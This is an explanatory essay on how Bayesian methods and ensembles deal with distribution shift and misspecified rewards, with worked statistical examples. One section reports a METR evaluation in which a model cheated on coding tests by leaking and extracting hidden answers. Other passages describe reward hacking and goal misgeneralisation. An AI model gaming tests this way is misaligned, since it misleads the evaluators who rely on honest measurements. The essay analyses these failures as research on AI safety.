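# Distribution shift and misspecified rewards as forms of uncertainty in AI

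## Distribution shift, misspecified rewards and the standard ways of measuring uncertainty

Machine learning builds software by fitting it to examples or to a score, instead of having a programmer write the rules. Such software can fail because it had too few examples, because it meets situations unlike the ones it learned from (distribution shift), or because the score it learned to raise differs from what its designers wanted (reward misspecification). Statisticians have good tools for dealing with too few examples, chiefly Bayesian inference and ensembles, which estimate the uncertainty of each prediction. It is much less clear whether these tools can handle distribution shift or reward misspecification.

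*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a list of research problems about accidents in AI systems, puts misspecified rewards and distribution shift under separate headings. One of its examples is an office-cleaning robot. If its designers reward it for an environment free of messes, the robot might disable its own vision so that it finds none. A robot with a sound objective could still do harm on a factory floor, because strategies that worked in the office are dangerous there. According to the paper, a wrong objective leads to harmful results "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data", whereas a robot with the right objective would behave well if its beliefs were perfect. The paper does not treat this division between a problem of values and a problem of knowledge as absolute, since it also raises the idea of giving an agent a probability distribution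 over reward functions instead of a single one.

### Noise and model uncertainty

In supervised learning, the most common setting, a learner receives pairs $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_N, y_N)$. Each $x$ is an input, such as an eye scan, and each $y$ is a label, such as a diagnosis. From a set of hypotheses, each a rule for turning inputs into predictions, the learner looks for one with low error on the pairs. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) describes the standard picture, in which the learner treats all the cases as independent draws from one fixed probability distribution.

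Even then the prediction for a new input is uncertain, and for two quite different reasons. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate noise with a coin flip: the best possible model of a coin can still offer only probabilities for heads and tails. For the other kind they ask whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Somebody who knows no Swahili may be split fifty-fifty again, but a dictionary settles the matter. The technical names are aleatoric uncertainty for the noise and epistemic uncertainty, or model uncertainty, for the lack of knowledge. Model uncertainty is uncertainty about which hypothesis in a given set is true, and more data of the same kind would reduce it. (Usage varies. Hüllermeier and Waegeman themselves keep "model uncertainty" for doubt about whether the set of hypotheses was well chosen.)

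### The Bayesian average and the ensemble

Bayesian inference handles model uncertainty by keeping every hypothesis in play. It starts from a prior, a probability $p(h)$ for each hypothesis $h$ before any data come in, and updates it on the data $D$ by Bayes' rule:

$$p(h \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid h)\, p(h)}{\sum_{h'} p(D \mid h')\, p(h')}$$

The result is the posterior. Hypotheses that made the observed data likely gain probability and the others lose it. To predict the label of a new input $x$, one averages the predictions of all the hypotheses, each weighted by its posterior probability:

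$$p(y \mid x, D) = \sum_h p(y \mid x, h)\, p(h \mid D)$$

Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 80% of the time, each with prior probability one half. Three heads in a row have probability 0.125 if the coin is fair and 0.512 if it is biased, so the posterior is about 20% fair and 80% biased. The Bayesian average probability of heads on the next toss is then about $0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.74$. Further tosses would soon settle which kind of coin it is, but the result of the next toss would still be uncertain.

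The calculation assumes realizability, meaning that one of the hypotheses under consideration is true. When all of them are false, which is called hypothesis misspecification, the posterior probabilities still add up to one, and more data can concentrate them on a wrong answer. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, give the example of a model that contains only straight lines and so cannot represent even a simple curve.

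For a neural network, a hypothesis is one setting of all the network's weights, often millions of numbers. The sum becomes an integral that nobody can compute exactly. The popular substitute is an ensemble: several models that engineers train for the same task, usually with the same procedure and different random starting points, and whose outputs they then combine. If member $k$ of $K$ predicts a mean $\mu_k$ with a variance $\sigma_k^2$ for its own estimate of the noise, the combined mean and variance, which appear in an equivalent form in *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), are

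$$\mu = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mu_k, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \sigma_k^2 + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} (\mu_k - \mu)^2$$

The left-hand term of the variance is the average noise, and the right-hand term is the spread of the members' means, which is a proxy for model uncertainty. If three models forecast tomorrow's temperature as 20, 22 and 24 degrees, each with a noise variance of 1, the ensemble's mean is 22 and its variance is $1 + 2.67 = 3.67$. A cautious user might then act on a low plausible estimate, such as the mean minus one standard deviation, instead of the mean, an approach researchers call pessimism.

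Both methods are Bayesian in the sense that they average predictions over several settings of the weights. Ordinary training keeps a single setting, which amounts to putting all of the posterior probability on it. Wilson and Izmailov point out that very different settings often fit the same data well, so averaging a handful of them, found by separate training runs, can come closer to the true Bayesian average than the usual approximations do. Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, prove that deep ensembles are exactly equivalent to Bayesian averaging under a prior learned from the data, which puts all its probability on settings that fit the data as well as possible. Since those settings fit equally well, applying Bayes' rule doesn't change their probabilities, and the posterior equals the prior.

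The proof is probably less reassuring than the word "exact" suggests. It assumes that each training run reaches the best possible fit, and its prior records where the training runs ended up rather than anyone's considered judgement about the world. If all the runs ended up with the same mistake, the spread is small and doesn't reveal the mistake. This is shared error, the part of the error common to all members. Rudner and Toner (2024) warn in *Key Concepts in AI Safety* that several models may give the same incorrect answer, and that no one can verify in advance that they won't.

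### Distribution shift

Rudner and Toner explain distribution shift with the example of a self-driving car trained on the roads of San Francisco. The car is more likely to fail in a Boston winter because its training data contained hardly any snow. Engineers can prepare for the move if they expect it, but shifts that nobody foresaw are a harder problem.

*Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) sets out the usual kinds of distribution shift, using $p$ for probabilities in training and $q$ for probabilities in use. In covariate shift, the inputs change but their relation to the labels stays the same ($q(x) \neq p(x)$ but $q(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x)$). Snow is an example, so long as the right way to drive on snow is the same in both cities. In concept shift, the relation changes but the inputs don't ($q(y \mid x) \neq p(y \mid x)$ while $q(x) = p(x)$). *Bias Assessment and Data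 Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives an example from chest X-rays, where certain hazy patches once labelled "bacterial pneumonia" might be labelled "COVID-19 pneumonia" after 2020. In label shift, the labels become more or less common but each label goes with the same sort of inputs as before, as when a disease spreads and its symptoms stay the same.

A method that becomes less confident far from its data would respond correctly to covariate shift, where the old data remain true but give little information about the new region. Under pure concept shift, the old data are wrong about the new setting, but the method would be as confident as before because the inputs look exactly as they did. No amount of extra data from the old setting would help.

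### Policies, rewards and reward hacking

Many AI systems follow a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action or output in each situation. Reinforcement learning trains a policy, by trial and error, to make a number called the reward as large as possible. The true reward is the function that would score outcomes as the designers intend, but nobody observes it directly. The system instead optimises a proxy reward, which people wrote down or a model learned. Reward misspecification is a difference between the true and proxy rewards that changes which behaviour scores best. A proxy that doubled every true score would do no harm, because the same behaviour would still score best.

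Amodei and colleagues describe a cleaning robot that is rewarded for using bleach. The proxy looks sensible at first because a robot that uses more bleach has ordinarily cleaned more, but the robot may pour the bleach down the drain to earn the reward. They connect this with Goodhart's law, the observation from economics that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. The resulting behaviour is called reward hacking. It raises the proxy reward by exploiting the proxy's errors, while the true reward stalls or falls.

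This happens in current systems. In June 2026 the research group METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) introduced the next month as its new flagship model. METR estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes people. It calls this the model's "50% time horizon". According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. A passing score is a proxy for solving the task, and Sol sometimes got the score without solving it. In one case it included code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected such cheating more often in Sol than in any public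 model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software.

The estimate then depended almost entirely on what METR did with those runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks |

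METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement, and it notes that the prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication. The episode is good evidence that a strong model will exploit a flawed score when it can, but it doesn't show what in the model's training produced this behavior.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

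For a chatbot nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers learn one. Raters see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better. A reward model, itself usually a language model with an altered output, then learns to give each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x, y)$ that predicts these choices. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, state as

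$$p(y_2 \text{ preferred to } y_1 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_2) - r(x, y_1)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding a constant to every score for a given prompt leaves the probabilities unchanged. This makes scores hard to compare across an ensemble, so Eisenstein and colleagues add a small penalty that pulls the scores towards zero.

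Developers then use the reward model to improve the policy. The simplest way is best-of-$n$ selection: draw $n$ responses from the policy and return the one with the highest score. The other way is reinforcement learning, which changes the policy $\pi$ itself so as to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\,[r(x, y)] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the policy before this stage of training and $\lambda$ sets the price of departing from it. The KL divergence is the average of $\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$ over the responses that $\pi$ produces, and it is large when $\pi$ often does what $\pi_0$ rarely does. Best-of-$n$ moves away from the starting policy too, though only slowly: its divergence is at most $\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$, or about 1.8 for $n = 16$.

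### Where the two problems meet

A reward model learns from a fixed set of comparisons, but optimising for higher reward changes the responses it has to judge, which causes distribution shift. Eisenstein and colleagues measured this effect. For each task and each of three model sizes, they trained 25 reward models, fine-tuning five times from each of five pretraining runs (the long first stage of training on general text). The 25 performed almost identically on held-out data similar to their training data. For the largest size, on summaries of Reddit posts, the average accuracy was 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time, both on the summaries and on a dialogue task. Reinforcement learning lowered their agreement further, most of all when $\lambda$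 was small.

The shift is also systematic. A response can score highest because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and searching harder for high-scoring responses turns up more overrated ones. Disagreement within an ensemble of reward models exposes some of these, but by no means all.

A policy can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. In goal misgeneralisation, a system keeps its abilities in a new setting but acts as if it were maximising a different reward. The term doesn't cover systems that simply become incompetent there. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations. One used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. During training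 the coin was always at the right-hand end, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, as skilfully as before.

The claim that the agent "ran past" the coin needs qualifying, because an agent can easily hit a coin on its route by accident. In a later test, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13% of levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may come only from skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin, in which case the agent had no internal basis for doubt about it.

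Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, stress that better reward design would not have prevented failures of this kind. In their main example, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When paired with a partner that took a wrong order, it kept following and collected repeated penalties, even though it could observe its own reward. In their account, two policies can perform equally well in training but behave differently afterwards, and which one the agent learns depends on chance and the learning method's inductive biases.

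This resembles ordinary model uncertainty, because the training data cannot separate two hypotheses, "get the coin" and "go right". But an ensemble built in the usual way, by changing the random seed, would probably have agreed on running right, since Langosco and colleagues saw the same behaviour across several seeds. Changing the training data helped far more. When just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agents went for the coin much more often, but somebody had to suspect beforehand that the coin might not always be at the right-hand wall.

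## Whether both problems are just uncertainty about a model

An agent that gave even a small probability to the coin lying elsewhere would have had a reason to look for it before running right. This suggests a general remedy. Let $e$ be a hypothesis about the conditions a system will meet in use, and $R$ a hypothesis about the true reward. The designers put a prior over all pairs $(e, R)$, update it on all the evidence $D$, and have the system take the action $a$ with the highest expected value:

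$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_{e, R} p(e, R \mid D)\; \mathbb{E}[R \mid a, e]$$

If this works, distribution shift and reward misspecification are both just model uncertainty, over a larger set of hypotheses than learners usually consider. Concept shift, which an ordinary ensemble can't detect, is included as the hypothesis that the old labels no longer apply.

Suppose a cleaning robot thinks there is a 90% chance that its designers want it to use bleach and a 10% chance that they want clean floors without waste. Pouring bleach down the drain is worth 10 under the first goal and −200 under the second. Ordinary cleaning is worth 8 under the first and 10 under the second. The expected value of pouring is $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 200 = -11$, against 8.2 for cleaning. A robot that maximizes expected value therefore cleans properly without a separate principle of caution, even though it is nearly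 certain of the wrong goal. If asking the designers meant only a small loss of value, the robot could use the same calculation to decide when to ask.

In the forum essay *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Abram Demski (2019) gives a fair statement of an argument he ends up rejecting. The argument is that once a probability distribution captures our uncertainty about what to value, maximising expected value is the best we can do by our own standards. Anyone who treats distribution shift or reward misspecification as a different kind of problem therefore has to explain what the expected-value calculation leaves out.

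### The optimizer's curse

One success of the reduction comes from decision analysis. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) studied what happens when somebody estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero, the chosen option will on average turn out worse than its estimate, because an option is more likely to be picked if its value was overestimated.

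If three options are all truly worth zero and the estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. With thirty options the average is about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in the forum post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. The expected disappointment, which is the average amount by which the chosen option's estimate exceeds its true value, shrinks when the true values lie further apart, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first calculated. Their *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives 0.21 at a separation of 2, not the original 0.05. At that separation the analyst picks the best option 92% of the time, so choosing well does not prevent the disappointment.

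Smith and Winkler's cure is to treat each estimate as evidence about the true value and apply Bayes' rule. Suppose the true values $\mu_i$ follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\tau^2$, and each estimate is $V_i = \mu_i + \varepsilon_i$, where the noise $\varepsilon_i$ has variance $\sigma^2$. The corrected value is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\mu_i \mid V_i] = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\, V_i$$

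The noisier the estimates, the more the correction pulls them towards zero. With 100 options and $\tau^2 = \sigma^2 = 1$, the estimates have variance 2. The highest of 100 standard normal draws averages about 2.5, so the highest estimate averages $2.5 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 3.5$. The correction halves this to about 1.8, which matches the average true value of the chosen option.

As long as the probabilities are right, the corrected values don't have the same problem as the original estimates, although a commenter on the forum post objected that they must, since they are estimates too. The original estimates are unbiased given the true values, which the chooser doesn't know, while the corrected values are unbiased given the original estimates, which are all the chooser has. Picking the highest corrected value uses no information beyond those estimates, so it can't introduce a new bias.

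Now suppose that the noise variance is really 4 but the analyst still believes it is 1:

| Average over many decisions | Noise variance 1, assumed 1 | Noise variance 4, assumed 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 3.5 | 5.6 |
| Corrected claim | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| Actual value of the choice | 1.8 | 1.1 |

The correction still helps, but the claim is now two and a half times the actual value. An alert analyst would notice that the estimates have a variance of 5 where the assumptions predict 2, but couldn't work out what is wrong from the estimates alone. If the true values had variance 4 and the noise variance 1, the 100 estimates would look exactly the same, and the right claim would be 4.5 instead of 1.1. To tell the two cases apart, the analyst would need repeated independent estimates of the same options, or to see how some of those options turned out.

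*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, stresses that the curse makes people overoptimistic about a choice, though the choice itself may be fine. This is true when all the estimates are equally noisy, because correcting them doesn't change their order. When some are noisier than others, the correction can change the choice too. Another commenter on the forum post imagined ten boxes of gold coins with estimates written on them. One estimate, 50, was almost free of noise. The other nine were very noisy, and the highest of them was 60. Those nine boxes each held 45 coins, so anyone who chose the highest estimate would have picked a worse box.

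### Four premises

Treating both problems as uncertainty about a model works in the left-hand column of the table and fails in the right-hand column. The columns differ only in an assumption about the noise. In general, this approach needs four things: the truth must be among the hypotheses (realizability), the prior must be sensible where the data give no information, the system must correctly model how the true reward produces its evidence, and the computation must come close to the ideal. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) notes that an action can be Bayes-optimal, meaning best according to the agent's beliefs, however badly those beliefs match reality.

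Demski distinguishes realizability from the stronger assumption that the prior is objectively correct, meaning that the true values are in fact drawn from it. The figure of 1.8 above relies on the stronger assumption. Realizability requires only that the prior give the truth some weight, so a prior with poor weights can recover when informative data come in. In ordinary prediction, even a false hypothesis may be accurate enough. A straight line, for example, can follow a gentle curve closely over the range that the data cover. After a shift, the system may have to predict where the curve has bent away from the line, and the line's accuracy over the old range doesn't help there.

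With rewards, it isn't even clear what realizability would mean. Demski doubts that people have one true utility function (a score for every outcome that captures all their preferences), or that a machine's list would include it if they did. He adds that an agent is a small part of the world it reasons about, so its hypotheses can't contain all of it. His essay was prompted by Stuart Armstrong's claim to have defeated Goodhart's law with Bayesian uncertainty. In a reply, Armstrong agreed that realizability is necessary, but proposed to get it by definition. He would define the desired utility function as whatever a specified procedure constructs from human preferences, and make the set of candidates so large that it surely contains the result. This seems to me to move the difficulty into specifying the procedure, though it may be easier to work on there.

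The demand on the prior follows directly from Bayes' rule. For two hypotheses $h_1$ and $h_2$,

$$\frac{p(h_1 \mid D)}{p(h_2 \mid D)} = \frac{p(D \mid h_1)}{p(D \mid h_2)} \times \frac{p(h_1)}{p(h_2)}$$

When both hypotheses make the data equally likely, the middle ratio is 1 and the odds stay at their prior value. This hardly matters in ordinary prediction, because hypotheses that agree on all the data usually agree on the next case too. But in CoinRun, "get the coin" and "go right" keep their prior odds however long training lasts, and they disagree once the coin moves. The cleaning robot also depends on its prior. If that prior gave 0.5% instead of 10% to the designers hating waste, pouring would be worth about 8.95 and cleaning about 8.0, so the robot would pour the bleach away. The *AISC team report* (2023), from the research programme AI Safety Camp, notes that the best-scoring actions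 usually lie away from the region where designers have much data about true value. The agent therefore relies on its prior to judge the actions it is most inclined to take.

Assumptions about how the evidence arises are a more serious problem for rewards than for anything else. Someone training a weather model can later observe the temperature it predicted, but the only evidence about the true reward is ratings, instructions and written scores that are supposed to depend on it. Suppose raters favour a confident tone by one point on the Bradley-Terry scale, so that they pick the confident one of two equally good answers 73% of the time. A learner that assumes the raters are unbiased will conclude that confidence is worth a point, and more comparisons will only make it more certain. A learner that allows for biased raters does better, but it can learn only that the value of confidence and the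 raters' bias add up to one point. How it divides that point between them still depends on its prior. Under distribution shift, the corresponding assumption is about how old data relate to new conditions. Standard methods assume that there is no difference, and a method that allows for one needs some idea of which differences are likely.

As for computation, every practical method for neural networks only approximates the sum. In ordinary prediction, engineers can check the approximation on held-out data and fix it if it does badly. They can't do this for conditions they haven't yet encountered. In *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, Malinin and Gales (2018) say that the networks sampled by a Bayesian method should agree near the training data and disagree more as inputs get farther from it. They consider it difficult to choose a prior and an approximation that guarantee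 this for networks with tens of millions of weights, and experiments with shifted inputs have supported this view.

### How optimisation finds the remaining errors

No one expects to meet all four premises perfectly, so it matters how much harm a small failure does. In prediction it usually does little, since a rare error has little effect on average accuracy. Optimisation can make a rare error more harmful because it selects extreme values, which may be the erroneous ones.

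Suppose one option in 10,000 has a flaw that lifts its estimate above that of every sound option, though its true value is terrible. A test on randomly chosen options would hardly reveal the problem. If a system picks the best-looking of 100 options, the chance that it picks a flawed one is about 1%. If it picks from 100,000, the chance is over 99.99%, even though the estimates are just as accurate. *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment* uses the name "Goodhart's curse" for this combination of Goodhart's law with the optimizer's curse. The effect of a wider search depends on the kind of error. In the worked example with normal distributions, a wider search still finds better options, though they are not as good as their estimates.

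Averaging over many possible rewards doesn't necessarily protect against misspecification. Demski's informal argument is that a mixture of imperfect reward functions is itself an imperfect reward function. His more exact argument applies even if the true reward is in the mixture. Suppose every reward function ranges from 0 to 1 and the true one has weight $w$. An outcome that is worst for the true reward but best for all the others scores $1 - w$, while one that is best for the true reward and worst for the others scores only $w$. So whenever $w$ is below one half, the optimum may be an outcome that scores 0 on the true reward.

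Armstrong answered that this assumes value grows roughly in proportion to resources. If the candidate functions fall steeply when any one important thing is missing, an optimiser will keep a little of everything, and losses to the true reward will probably be limited. Demski thought that candidates fitted to the same evidence would overlap a lot, making it hard to satisfy most of them while entirely failing one, but he wasn't convinced that this is enough.

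I think this part of the argument against the reduction is weaker than it looks. If 20% really is the right probability for a reward function, then sacrificing it for large gains on the others is a reasonable gamble, even if the result is bad when the gamble fails. The problem arises when an engineer has chosen the weights only for convenience, because a system that optimises hard will rely on them completely.

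For ordinary disappointment, Demski suggests calibrating the estimates so that nobody could improve them by systematically moving them up or down according to their size. An analyst who kept seeing estimates of 2.8 followed by actual values of 1.1 would learn to discount them, even without knowing what was wrong with the model. Bayesian updating doesn't guarantee calibration when every hypothesis is false. But learning from disappointments requires a record of them, and Demski concedes that extreme values, which are rare in any record, would remain a concern. If nobody observes the true reward, there may be no record at all.

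### Where shift belongs among the kinds of uncertainty

Researchers also disagree about whether to count distribution shift as a kind of uncertainty of its own. Malinin and Gales say yes. They call it distributional uncertainty and add a layer to the Bayesian average. With $\theta$ for the network's weights and $\mu$ for a list of class probabilities, their formula is

$$P(y \mid x, D) = \iint \underbrace{p(y \mid \mu)}_{\text{noise}}\; \underbrace{p(\mu \mid x, \theta)}_{\text{distributional}}\; \underbrace{p(\theta \mid D)}_{\text{model}}\; d\mu\, d\theta$$

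Their network, called a Prior Network, outputs one positive number for each class. The predicted probability of a class is its number divided by the sum of all the numbers. With three classes, the outputs (100, 100, 100) and (1, 1, 1) both give each class a probability of one third, but the large numbers represent a familiar kind of input that could equally well belong to any of the classes, while the small numbers represent an unfamiliar input. Engineers can use this distinction to decide where to collect more data. On small image benchmarks, Prior Networks detected unfamiliar inputs better than earlier methods did.

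Malinin and Gales get this behaviour by training the network on examples of both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so designers must already have some idea of what unfamiliar inputs look like. The extra layer also depends on the input $x$, so it would miss pure concept shift, as an ensemble does. Malinin and Gales acknowledge that the Bayesian framework treats distributional uncertainty as part of model uncertainty. *Regression Prior Networks* (2020), a later paper on the method, divides uncertainty into only noise and "knowledge uncertainty", the same two components that an ensemble gives.

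Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, put distribution shift inside epistemic uncertainty, as one of five sources. The other four are hypotheses too simple for the truth, systematic error from the way a model learns, the accident of which data came in, and the randomness of training. Their complaint is that standard methods measure only a part of this. For a prediction $\hat f(x)$ of a quantity with true mean $f(x)$, the expected squared error is

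$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y - \hat f(x))^2\big] = \underbrace{\sigma^2(x)}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\big(f(x) - \mathbb{E}\hat f(x)\big)^2}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\big(\hat f(x)\big)}_{\text{variance}}$$

where the averages run over possible training sets and random seeds. An ensemble trained on one dataset with different seeds sees part of the variance and none of the bias. Jiménez and colleagues tried this on an artificial curve that wiggles rapidly on the left, where there is almost no noise. The ensemble smoothed over the wiggles. It reported low model uncertainty there, and put its own systematic error down to noise in the data. A user would have concluded that more data couldn't help, which is the opposite of the truth. This happened without any distribution shift.

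Others reject the two-way division altogether. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, a 2025 paper, points out that a coin toss counts as noise until someone knows the coin's exact physical state, so the two kinds of uncertainty can be distinguished only within a chosen model. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, in *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, find that popular definitions of the two terms contradict each other. Bickford Smith and colleagues think researchers use the two terms for too many different quantities. They would start from the decision at hand and the loss from getting it wrong, and then ask how far new data would reduce the expected loss. They also call it misleading to claim, as an influential earlier paper did, that epistemic uncertainty rises for inputs away from the training data while noise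 does not.

Hoarau (2026), in *Can we trust our models?*, is more hopeful. He accepts that a model's spread can't reveal its bias, but argues that users can test whether to trust it. Suppose three members of an ensemble give probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for some disease. Their mean is 0.5 and their variance is 0.06. If half of all patients with this pattern of predictions have the disease, the members' average squared distance from the true frequency is also 0.06, and the reported uncertainty is right. If 80% have it, the average squared distance is 0.15 and the ensemble is overconfident. The test is useful, but it needs labelled cases from the population in question, so a car's model that passes in San Francisco may still fail in Boston.

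I don't think the choice among these schemes matters much. Calling the uncertainty from shift epistemic is reasonable, since knowledge would remove it, but the term gives a method no new information. All the schemes also assume there is a correct label to be uncertain about, and with a misspecified reward the labels themselves are in question.

AI safety researchers debated the same point on an online forum while discussing the research programme of Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who wants to build safer AI on Bayesian methods. One participant defended the Bayesian part of the programme because ordinary neural networks don't reliably detect unfamiliar inputs. A sceptic asked why a Bayesian model should do any better. The sceptic argued that if its prior resembles the built-in tendencies of neural networks, the posterior will contain many networks that have all learned the same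 misleading correlation, much as an ensemble would. If some other prior is better, the sceptic asked, why not train an ordinary network to match it?

The defender granted that a Bayesian learner with such a prior would behave much like a very large ensemble, and said he wasn't claiming that Bayesian methods solve the problem in practice. He thought they might still need less computation than an enormous ensemble, be easier to prove theorems about, or reason better about very unlikely events, and that their priors might be easier for people to read. The sceptic saw real value only in the readable prior, and thought an ensemble of interpretable models would provide most of that value without Bayesian methods. Both expected good behaviour on unfamiliar inputs to come from the choice of prior, but neither proposed a specific one.

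## Bayesian networks and ensembles on inputs unlike the training data

The usual prior for a Bayesian neural network gives every weight its own normal distribution centred on zero. Training narrows the distribution of each weight that affects the network's predictions on the training data. A weight that affects none of those predictions keeps its prior, just as the goals "get the coin" and "go right" kept their prior odds in CoinRun. Under covariate shift, such a weight may start to affect the network's predictions.

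*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) analyzes how Bayesian neural networks behave on inputs unlike the training data. Its main example is MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. Many pixels near the border, called "dead pixels" in the paper, are black (value zero) in every training image.

### The dead-pixel lemma

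A neuron in the first layer of a simple network multiplies each pixel $x^i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds up the products and a constant $b$, and applies a function $\phi$ to the total:

$$z = \phi\Big(\sum_i w_i x^i + b\Big)$$

If pixel $k$ was always zero in training, then $w_k x^k$ was zero whatever the value of $w_k$, so the probability of the training data doesn't depend on $w_k$. Let $W_{-k}$ stand for all the other weights. As long as the prior treats $w_k$ as independent of them, Bayes' rule gives

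$$p(W \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid W_{-k})\, p(W_{-k})}{p(D)}\; p(w_k) = p(W_{-k} \mid D)\; p(w_k)$$

The posterior for $w_k$ is therefore its prior.

Suppose the prior on $w_k$ is $N(0,1)$, and camera noise gives the pixel a value of 3 in deployment. The product $3w_k$ then has mean 0 and standard deviation 3. A linear model adds this product to the others to make its prediction. If the prediction would otherwise have had mean 10 and standard deviation 0.5, it now has mean 10 and standard deviation $\sqrt{0.25 + 9} \approx 3.04$. The wider range is reasonable, since the data contain no evidence about the pixel's effect.

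Most neural networks are nonlinear, and a common choice for $\phi$ is the ReLU function, which keeps positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Take a neuron whose other inputs add up to 1, so it would normally output 1. Once $3w_k$ is added, the total is negative in 37% of the networks sampled from the posterior, and the average output rises to 1.76. A neuron whose other inputs add up to −1 should output 0, but its average is now 0.76. The positive and negative values of $w_k$ no longer cancel, because the ReLU cuts off the negative totals. The later layers were trained to work with outputs of 1 and 0, and they now receive distorted values from many neurons at once. Izmailov and colleagues also prove that, under some technical conditions, when the new input is large enough, a sampled network's predicted class no longer depends on the rest of the image.

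The single best-fit network, by contrast, uses the setting of the weights with the highest posterior density. The data don't constrain $w_k$, and the density of $N(0,1)$ is highest at zero, so the best-fit value is zero. The noisy pixel then contributes $3 \times 0 = 0$, and the prediction doesn't change. Ordinary training ends up close to this solution because it usually penalises large weights and starts from small ones.

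The best-fit network does well here because noise at the border is unrelated to the digit. If the dead input were a warning light that had never come on in training, the same network's confidence would not change when the light came on. The linear Bayesian model would become less certain, as a cautious designer would want.

As with dead pixels, the posterior equals the prior along any direction in which the training inputs never varied. For example, if two neighbouring pixels were equally bright in every training image, the data would constrain only the sum of their weights, and the difference between the weights would keep its prior. Noise that makes the two pixels differ would make the network's output depend on that difference. Convolutional networks apply one small set of weights to every patch of an image, so for them the result applies to patches rather than whole images. Moving a digit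 sideways leaves most patches unchanged, but random noise changes them all, so these networks should cope much better with movement than with noise.

### What the experiments measured

This theory explains a surprising result from an earlier paper, *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021), which examined how a Bayesian network behaves without the usual computational shortcuts. The paper used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that would reproduce the exact posterior if it ran for long enough. The network had 20 layers and sorted the small photographs in CIFAR-10 into ten classes. Sampling took as much computation as 60 million passes through the data in ordinary training. A similar run on a modern language model would require too much computation to be practical.

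On ordinary test images, the Bayesian average over 720 sampled networks was more accurate than an ensemble of 50 networks. The researchers then corrupted the images in 16 ways, including blur and added noise, at five levels of intensity. On these images the Bayesian average did worse than every other method, and at high intensities it did worse than a single conventionally trained network. At the strongest level of the "pixelate" corruption, it classified 44% of the images correctly, compared with 69% for a single best-fit network, although it had been about five points ahead on clean images.

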